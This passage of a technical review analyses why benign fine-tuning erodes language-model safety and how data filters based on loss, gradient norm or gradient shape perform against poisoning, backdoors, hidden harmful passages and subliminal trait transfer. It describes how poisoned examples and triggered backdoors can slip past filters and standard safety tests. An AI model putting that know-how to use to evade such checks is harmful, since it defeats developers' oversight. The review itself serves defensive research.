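Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for that (the hats below) and then changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}$$

If every gradient is multiplied by 0.2, the average $m$ shrinks to a fifth and $v$ to a twenty-fifth, so $\sqrt{v}$ also shrinks to a fifth and the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ stays the same. Only $\epsilon$ makes any difference, and its usual value of $10^{-8}$ is too small to matter much. For example, if LoRA trains 80 million parameters, a gradient of norm 0.1 has a typical entry of about 0.00001, which is a thousand times larger than $\epsilon$.

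Clipping shrinks only the gradients that exceed the limit, so it isn't a uniform reduction. But if nearly every batch's gradient exceeds the limit, nearly all are clipped to norm 0.5 in one run and 0.1 in the other, and Adam takes almost the same steps in both. That may be why the two runs ended up about equally unsafe, but Bach and colleagues don't report how often gradients exceeded the limit.

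A better test would clip each example's gradient separately before averaging the batch. Clipping the combined gradient leaves each example's share of it unchanged. If one example has a gradient norm of 17 and the others have norms of 1, its contribution is still 17 times as large as each of theirs. Clipping each example's gradient to a norm of 1 would make the contributions equal in size without changing their directions.

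Although the clipping test is weak, the choice of optimizer is a reason to doubt that gradient size is the cause. Bach and colleagues found that training on only large-gradient examples did more damage than training on only moderate ones. But they used AdamW, which cancels any difference in scale that a whole training set shares, so something else about the large-gradient examples probably did most of the damage.

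Adam also makes it less likely that one huge gradient could push the model out of its safety basin. Suppose an enormous gradient $g$ follows a long run of tiny ones. With the usual settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$), $m$ is then about $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ about $0.032g$, so the parameter changes by roughly 3.2 times the learning rate, however large $g$ is. Consistency matters more than size under Adam, because a parameter moves by about the learning rate at every step if its gradient keeps the same sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. If short answers all push the model towards terseness, their gradients could be unusually consistent.

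Gradient size still matters when large and small gradients share a batch, because the large ones dominate the average. So it could affect ordinary fine-tuning even if it can't explain the difference between the separate groups.

### The smallest gradients and the pretrained direction

If large gradients do the damage, training on the smallest ones should be safest. Bach and colleagues compared the fifth of the data with the smallest norms with their usual selection of moderate ones:

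| Model | Attack success, smallest | Attack success, moderate | Task score, smallest | Task score, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 10.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 58.1% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer for every model and lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points, though both Qwen models still scored higher on the tasks than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues read this as a steady relationship between gradient size and lost safety. But small-gradient examples in Dolly also have the longest answers and the lowest loss, so the length and total-change explanations predict the same order.

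They also looked for a link with gradient direction. They subtracted the aligned model's parameters from the pretrained model's, called the result the reversion direction, and measured the cosine between the reversion direction and the gradients of 500 Dolly examples. With billions of parameters, almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles, so they used only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the network.

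In the final layer, larger gradients tended to have higher cosines. The paper highlights correlations of 0.41 for one attention component in Qwen2.5 and 0.18 for the feed-forward part of Llama. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in cosine that gradient size accounts for, about 17% and 3%. In the feed-forward part of Llama, the average cosine was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for moderate ones, and the correlation over Llama's whole final layer was −0.05. The middle layers of both models showed no effect. It is somewhat unclear which Qwen model this was, because the main text gives these figures for the 7-billion-parameter version and the appendix gives identical ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

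The sign of the cosine is a bigger problem. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so if a gradient points from the aligned model towards the pretrained one, a training step on it moves the parameters away from the pretrained model, which is the opposite of reversion. Bach and colleagues may have flipped the sign without mentioning it, but as they define the terms, a positive cosine counts against their explanation. They call this analysis preliminary and say their main support is the clipping test, but the Adam optimizer undermines that test.

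Other groups have found better evidence that gradient direction matters. He, Xia and Henderson scored Alpaca examples without using gradient size and still identified the damaging ones. Reddy and colleagues made models safer by filtering on gradient direction.

Guo and colleagues accept that gradient direction affects how bad the damage is but argue that it isn't the root cause. They fine-tuned models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients pointed least towards harmful answers, and neither the standard Llama-3.1-8B nor two versions with extra safety training stayed safe. Attack success for the latter two still reached 54% and 55%, compared with 83% and 63% for random examples. All these runs used full fine-tuning, so gentler training might have left a larger gap between the selected and random examples.

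### Short answers and the first few tokens

Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, which make up most of a short answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1% without any safety training. So safety training could succeed by changing only how a reply opens. On harmful answers, the two models' predictions also differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

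At the average answer lengths in Bach and colleagues' audit of Dolly, the first five tokens make up 43% of the answer in the large-gradient group, 9% in the moderate group and 2% in the small-gradient group. Training on short answers therefore concentrates on the first few tokens, where refusals begin. A model that learns to answer trivia questions without preamble may start to answer harmful requests the same way.

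Qi and colleagues then restricted how much fine-tuning could change those opening tokens. Their method multiplies the ordinary gradient of each token's loss by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. The weight is 1 at the start and falls as training makes the token more likely. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that.

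These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate of 1.5% before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted | Task score, ordinary | Task score, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restriction prevented most of the damage to safety without dropping any examples, although it lowered the GSM8K score by four points. With a Gemma model, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data hardly reduced safety, so there was little damage to prevent. The restriction also limits how much the model changes overall, so this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

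Guo and colleagues found more direct signs that a model's ability to refuse survives fine-tuning and only the opening of its reply goes wrong. They fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples, then made them start their replies with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for one with much less. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) focuses on particular tokens instead of positions. It identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions, in order to protect them during fine-tuning.

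Still, length can't be the whole explanation. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that benign examples with unusually large gradients weakened safety. Over 90% of these examples had very short answers, but the effect remained after correcting for length. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that short answers get higher risk scores when gradients are unscaled, even though they don't always do more harm. In the DataShield experiments, the most damaging Dolly examples had much longer answers than the safest ones.

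Guo and colleagues also trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest on the length-corrected score of Guan and colleagues, which comes close to an outside test of filtering by size. Avoiding the outliers gave modest protection in two of three cases. Attack success was 66.7% for the standard Llama, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples, and 61.8% for the version with a little extra safety training, compared with 83.0%. For the version with the most safety training, it was 70.6%, which is worse than the 63.4% for random examples.

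### How far the model moves

Fitting a high-loss example requires a bigger change in the model's predictions than fitting a low-loss one. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and is trained until it gives the token in the training data a probability of 0.95. If that token started at 0.9, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.02. If it started at 0.01, the divergence is 2.9, about 140 times as much. Dropping high-loss examples therefore limits how much the model's predictions change, which may explain most of the safety gain.

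Bach and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. For both models they tested on subsets of Dolly, attack success rose most with the subset that moved the model furthest from its aligned version and least with the subset that moved it least.

Research on forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, provides further support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of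 the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible divergence. Training on those labels caused the least forgetting of any method they tried, including reinforcement learning, which usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds the same advantage for reinforcement learning. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of general skills such as knowledge and coding, so their results don't show that refusals follow the same rule.

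Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested a method much closer to a loss-based filter. They fine-tuned models on short Python problems but ignored the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which masked between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens. With Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7%, and masking cut this drop to 0.2%. Masking also raised the coding score by 3.2%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 2.2%.

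The control experiments suggest that much of the forgetting comes from training too hard, regardless of which tokens are used. With Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the other scores by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced this drop to 8.6%, and masking the quarter with the *lowest* perplexity reduced it to 7.9%. With Llama, a learning rate 200 times smaller reduced the drop from 34.7% to 1.6% without any masking. Masking high-perplexity tokens still worked best.

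Wu and colleagues also tried to compare the methods at the same amount of change. The norm of the total parameter change in Llama was 17.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.55 with masking. They reduced the norm for ordinary fine-tuning to 0.54 with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training. Scores on other tasks still fell by 11.2%, whereas they rose by 1.9% with masking. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the size of the parameter change doesn't fully explain the harm from high-perplexity tokens.

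This comparison is suggestive but noisy, since another restrained run changed the parameters more (0.71) and lost only 3.5%. It also matches runs on parameter change, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of forgetting. The runs could still have differed a lot in KL divergence.

Wu and colleagues also say that training on code left refusals intact even when the model forgot a great deal. If so, forgetting and the loss of safety would need separate explanations. But in their safety table, performance on other tasks fell by an average of only 1.7% for Gemma and 1.6% for Llama, and the Llama figure matches the run with the tiny learning rate. They may not have tested the models that forgot the most for safety.

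*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* has more direct evidence on safety. It tracks Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples and measures how far the parameters move in a "danger" direction, which is the change produced by fine-tuning on harmful answers. At first the model moved about 6 units in that direction while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Small updates can apparently add up to a collapse in safety, so keeping each one small may not keep a model safe.

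Movement in a "safety" direction stayed near zero throughout. Comparing it with movement in the danger direction is a little unfair, because the danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction from DPO. Benign fine-tuning may resemble the danger direction partly because it is also supervised.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these experiments varies gradient size while holding both answer length and the total change in the model fixed. One that did could work like this:

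1. Score all of Dolly with the aligned model, and set aside the short answers (5 to 15 tokens, say) and the long ones (100 to 200).
2. From each set, take 1,000 examples with large gradient norms and 1,000 with small ones, keeping the mix of task types the same. This gives four groups.
3. Add the same 1,000 moderate examples to every group. Otherwise Adam would cancel much of the difference in size between groups.
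4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each group and save it every few steps.
5. Measure each saved model's KL divergence from the aligned model on ordinary prompts, and compare attack success at equal divergence instead of after equal numbers of steps.
6. Repeat everything with each example's gradient clipped to the same norm.

The prompts in step 5 have to be harmless. A model that has stopped refusing has already diverged on harmful requests, so matching the models there would hide the effect under study. It would also help to score each example's similarity to unsafe answers, as Reddy and colleagues do. The explanations then predict different results:

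| Main cause | Expected result at equal divergence |
|---|---|
| Gradient size | Large-norm groups are less safe at both lengths, until clipping equalises the examples |
| Gradient direction | Groups more similar to unsafe answers are less safe, even after clipping |
| Answer length | Short-answer groups are less safe at both norms |
| Total change | All four groups are about equally safe |

The causes may well act together, in which case the results would show how much each contributes. Each group would need more than one run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run such experiments once with fixed settings and have rarely explored the effect of the learning rate or the optimiser.

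Computing time shouldn't be much of an obstacle. At the speed Bach and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU, three passes over each group with five different samples of examples, both with and without clipping, would take about four hours. Computing a separate gradient for every example would add some time.

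## Whether harmful data can have low loss and small gradients

Most of the evidence for filtering by loss or gradient size comes from benign data, where nobody chose the examples to cause harm. A developer who accepts data from customers or the web also has to worry about poisoned examples, which an adversary adds to the training data to change the model's behaviour. The filter helps against poisoned examples only if they have high loss or large gradients.

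Openly harmful answers usually have high loss, because an aligned model would refuse and so gives them low probability. If a harmful answer already has low loss, the model is already likely to give it, and training on it changes the model little. The harder cases are patterns that a model learns so quickly that their loss falls before the filter acts, harmful passages inside long ordinary answers, and answers that look harmless but change how the model behaves in other contexts.

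### What a norm threshold guarantees

By the inner-product formula for one training step, an example with gradient $g$ can lower the safety score $S$ by at most about $\eta \lVert g \rVert \lVert \nabla S \rVert$. Suppose a filter drops every example with a norm above $\tau$, and let $B$ be the largest value that $\lVert \nabla S \rVert$ takes during training. Each example that passes can then do at most $\eta \tau B$ of damage. For $N$ such examples, again to first order,

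$$\text{total damage} \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta\, \lVert g_i \rVert B \le N \eta \tau B$$

The threshold limits the damage from one example, but the limit for the whole dataset grows with the number of examples, $N$. To keep that limit fixed, a developer who doubles the amount of data would have to halve the threshold.

In the Dolly audit by Bach and colleagues, the average norm in the large-gradient group was 12.4 times that in the small-gradient group. Thirteen average small gradients that point the same way therefore have a larger combined norm than one average large gradient. If the small gradients were all at right angles to each other, it would take 155 of them. The default filter keeps examples near the median, and only five of those are needed to exceed one large gradient if their gradients point the same way.

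This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels differences in scale, so under Adam a small norm offers even less protection.

Bach and colleagues used benign data, so their experiments don't settle whether small steps can add up to a serious loss of safety. There is no particular reason to expect the gradients of benign examples to point in a shared direction that reduces safety, but an adversary could choose examples whose gradients do. Limiting how many examples any untrusted source can contribute is a partial remedy, because it caps $N$ directly.

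### Poisoned examples that reach low loss first

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the output the attacker wants. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using nine attacks. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

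The trigger is a simple cue that always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it much sooner than it learns all the ways a cat can look. Loss tended to fall fastest for the more successful attacks.

The small-loss criterion would do badly when poisoned images have low loss. Suppose 10% of the images are poisoned, all of them with low loss, and a filter drops the 45% of images with the highest loss. The filter deletes only clean images, so the poisoned share rises to 18%.

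Dropping the images with the *lowest* loss doesn't work well either. The loss curves are averages, and some poisoned images still have high loss. Li and colleagues point out that several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the few that remain after filtering can be enough. By about epoch 20, many clean images have low loss too.

Their defence first widens the gap and then makes the network unlearn the trigger:

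1. In the early epochs, train normally on images with a loss above 0.5, but reverse the gradient for images below 0.5. This holds most clean images near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned ones drops too fast for the reversal to stop it.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Continue normal training on the rest, while *raising* the loss on the images set aside.

If 10% of the data is poisoned, step 2 leaves at least nine tenths of the poisoned images in the training set. Step 3 can still work because those images share a trigger and a target label with the ones set aside, so breaking the link between trigger and label on the images set aside also weakens it on the rest. Li and colleagues report that networks trained this way were almost as accurate as those trained on clean data, and that the backdoors worked about as often as random guessing. On a dataset with no poisoned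 images, however, step 3 would teach the network to misclassify some of the easiest clean images.

These results may not carry over to fine-tuning. An untrained ten-class image classifier has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, so loss can't distinguish poisoned images at the start of training. A pretrained language model already assigns low probability to a bizarre answer to an ordinary question, so that answer has high loss before any fine-tuning. A filter that scores examples with the original model might therefore catch crude backdoors that scoring later in fine-tuning would miss. It would be less useful against clean-label attacks, in which the recorded label is correct.

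### Certified defences and isolated gradients

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proposed a way to limit the total damage in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Suppose an adversary adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones, and each must belong to the set $F$ of examples that the filter accepts. Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the clean examples and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise the combined loss. Losses can't be negative, so the clean loss at $\hat\theta$ is no larger than the combined loss there. The combined loss at $\hat\theta$ is in turn no larger than at any other $\theta$. It follows that for every $\theta$,

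$$L_c(\hat\theta) \le L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in F} \ell(\theta; z)$$

For example, suppose some $\theta$ has a clean loss of 0.10, and the filter accepts only examples whose loss under $\theta$ is at most 4. If $\varepsilon = 0.03$, training on the poisoned data can't raise the clean loss above $0.10 + 0.03 \times 4 = 0.22$. If the filter accepted losses up to 20, the limit would be 0.70.

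The bound holds even if the adversary knows everything about the filter. It requires a filter that keeps the clean data, a set $F$ that the adversary can't influence, and training that finds the true minimum. These assumptions are reasonable for some linear classifiers but not for a language model. Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee can be weak. Two image datasets resisted poisoning well, but 3% poisoned data could raise the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang reported attacks that got past several common filters, including one based on training loss.

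A bound on average loss also does little to rule out backdoors, because a model can do well on clean data and still give a harmful answer whenever the input contains the trigger.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for gradients that are isolated, whatever their size. They study attacks that slightly alter training images to make a network misclassify one chosen test image. They argue that only a few of the altered images can be effective, and that these few end up with gradients far from those of other images in their class. Their defence groups examples by gradient during training and drops those with no near neighbours.

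This defence is sensible against that kind of attack, but it handles both of the main worries about loss-based filters poorly. A rare correct example, such as the lone penguin among songbirds, may well have an isolated gradient. Thirteen small gradients that point the same way are not isolated, because they are close to one another. An adversary who writes text can do more than slightly alter existing examples, so the argument that only a few examples can be effective may not apply.

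### GradSentry and an informed attacker

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter language-model data by the shape of each gradient. The gradient of the model's output layer is a matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, called singular values. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares $p_j$, and computes

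$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the gradient's strength and 1 if all 16 directions have equal shares. It doesn't depend on the gradient's size, because scaling the whole gradient leaves the shares unchanged. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because these examples have to both preserve normal behaviour and teach the response to the trigger. The filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and removes every example that scores above the valley between them.

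The tests of GradSentry used four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. Each attack trained Llama-2-7B to add a malicious link to its answer when the trigger appeared. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 50% to 99.5% of questions containing the trigger. GradSentry found every poisoned example, and after filtering the attacks never succeeded.

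They then tested the filter against an attacker who knew the score, the threshold rule and the layer the filter examines, and changed the poisoned examples to look more like clean ones. The filter still found every poisoned example in all four datasets (100% recall), and the malicious link never appeared.

The cost in clean data depends on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of removed examples that really are poisoned. When recall is 1,

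$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

On WebQA, F1 was 72.6% in one version of the test and 72.0% in the other, which gives a precision of about 57% and 56%, so 43% to 44% of the examples that the filter removed were clean. Because WebQA has only about 340 poisoned examples, that share amounts to roughly 260 of the 3,060 clean ones, or 8.5%, and accuracy didn't fall. On the other three datasets, fewer than 5% of the removed examples were clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran the filter on data with no poisoned examples, it removed 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the others.

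A developer may also not need perfect recall. GraCeFul, an older method that clusters gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned WebQA examples in the ordinary test, but the attacks still failed every time. Judging by its scores, it removed no clean examples.

GradSentry may partly be detecting longer answers. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per token, so it can't have more nonzero singular values than there are tokens in the loss. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a 3-token answer can score at most $\ln 3 / \ln 16 = 0.40$, while a 13-token answer can score up to 0.93. Answers to trivia questions are short, and the malicious link adds several words to them. The test with an informed attacker doesn't rule out this effect of length, because the attacker had to keep the link. Comparing poisoned examples with clean answers of the same length would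 test for it, and would also show whether the filter is usable on datasets where long answers are normal.

Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only against the attack they tried. They note that a stronger attacker could optimise the poisoned examples directly against the score.

### Harmful text inside benign examples

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang et al., 2026) studies training examples that contain a harmful request and answer alongside ordinary material. Two moderation models blocked these examples far less often than the same harmful text on its own.

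A loss-based filter is likely to have a similar problem, because it averages over the whole answer. Suppose a filter discards examples with an average loss above 3. It would discard a harmful 50-token passage with an average loss of 4. But if that passage is part of a 200-token answer whose other tokens average 0.8, the average loss for the whole answer is only 1.6, and the filter keeps it.

An and colleagues respond by weighting individual tokens. Like TOSS, their method compares two reference models, one aligned and one that has lost its alignment through training on harmful data. Let $p_a$ and $p_h$ be the probabilities that these models give a token. At the settings they use, the method multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by approximately

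$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{2p_a}{p_a + p_h}\right)$$

A token with a probability of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.5 under the harmful one gets a weight of 0.08, so it contributes little to training. As with TOSS, a token that is equally rare under both models is unaffected.

They fine-tuned three models on mathematics problems or dialogue summaries with harmful text from one of two sources mixed into each example. The table shows attack success after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the token weights:

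| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first source | 42.2% → 1.3% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 91.5% → 42.0% |
| Mathematics, second source | 37.7% → 2.9% | 54.5% → 26.5% | 59.7% → 19.0% |
| Summaries, first source | 77.2% → 48.7% | 83.3% → 40.9% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

An and colleagues' method beat the alternatives in all nine cases. One alternative, Qi and colleagues' restriction on opening tokens, left attack success between 20% and 83%. It protects the start of an answer, and here the harmful part could come later. But An and colleagues' claim that their method "consistently preserves safety alignment" is too strong. Attack success fell below 5% in only two cases, both with Llama, and Gemma still answered three quarters of the harmful requests after training on summaries.

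The method also depends on the harmful reference model. If that model hasn't learned a particular kind of harm, the two reference models give similar probabilities, the weight stays near 1, and the method fails to filter out the harmful tokens. An and colleagues acknowledge this.

### When the safety test misses the damage

An and colleagues also built a backdoor version of the attack, in which an ordinary question from the customer's task acts as the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2 complied with at most 1.8% of harmful requests without the trigger and up to 85.5% with it. Token weighting reduced the 85.5% figure to 26.3%.

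A model like this would probably pass a standard safety test, so GradShield, which scores the data only after a failed test, would release it without scoring any examples. Hu and colleagues exclude such backdoors, as well as cipher attacks, in which the harmful behaviour appears only in encoded text. They mention a cipher attack by Halawi and colleagues (2024) that evaded standard safety checks.

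The exclusion is reasonable for customers who damage a model by accident, but harder to accept for deliberate attacks, which Hu and colleagues also want to defend against. Scoring every dataset regardless of the test result would take about one extra epoch, but it might still miss backdoors. GradShield's score measures the effect on plain harmful requests, and a backdoor can leave the model's replies to those unchanged.

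### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up traits from data with no visible connection to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" much more often than before.

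The effect also occurs with computer code. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces it after removing every example that contained the word "cat" and using a second model to look for subtler references. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student.

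Nobody appears to have tested a loss-based filter on subliminal data, but there is good reason to doubt that one would work. Suppose the student gives 3 and 7 equal probability as the next digit, and the teacher's preference for cats makes it choose 3 in 60% of cases. Whichever digit appears, the student's loss is 0.69 and the gradient with respect to the two digits' logits has norm 0.71. A teacher without the trait would produce examples with exactly the same scores, so a filter that scores one example at a time can't detect the trait. But the average gradient over many examples is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, which moves the student towards the teacher's 60%.

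Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the data is about. A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$, and train the student to match the teacher's raw outputs under squared error. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the outputs differ by about $J\delta$, and

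$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert J\delta \rVert^2, \qquad \text{step} \approx \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{step} \cdot \delta \approx \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, so do the loss and the gradient, but the step never points away from the teacher. Small gradients therefore add up. The theorem applies only loosely to most of the experiments, because their teachers differ from the student by an instruction rather than by their parameters. Moving towards the teacher also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear.

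Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They found that the effect disappeared when they updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One version of Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

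Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Llama-3.1-8B named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as much data and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference. An adversary could presumably tune these settings only if the developer let customers choose them.

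Hadley and Gultepe also found a signal that a developer could look for before training. They gave some teachers a trait by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations instead of writing an instruction. The average gradient of the resulting data correlated with that vector, but the activations did not. The signal is the direction of the gradient averaged over a whole dataset, and it helps most if the developer already suspects a particular trait. Hadley and Gultepe report it only for teachers altered in this way.

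Egan and colleagues try to find a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the parameter changes. A trait should appear in each change to about the same small extent, while useful skills vary from task to task. Their method divides the average change by its variation across datasets. In one dimension at a time, it works like this:

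| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

In this invented case, the average change is mostly skill, but after the division the trait dominates. The developer can then amplify that direction to see how it affects the model's answers, and remove it if it looks harmful.

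In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and animal preferences, the method recovered the traits and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. It needs several varied datasets from the same teacher and a separate training run for each. It always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to judge what the direction means. Animal preferences are also much easier to recognise in a model's answers than a harmful tendency that shows only in rare situations.
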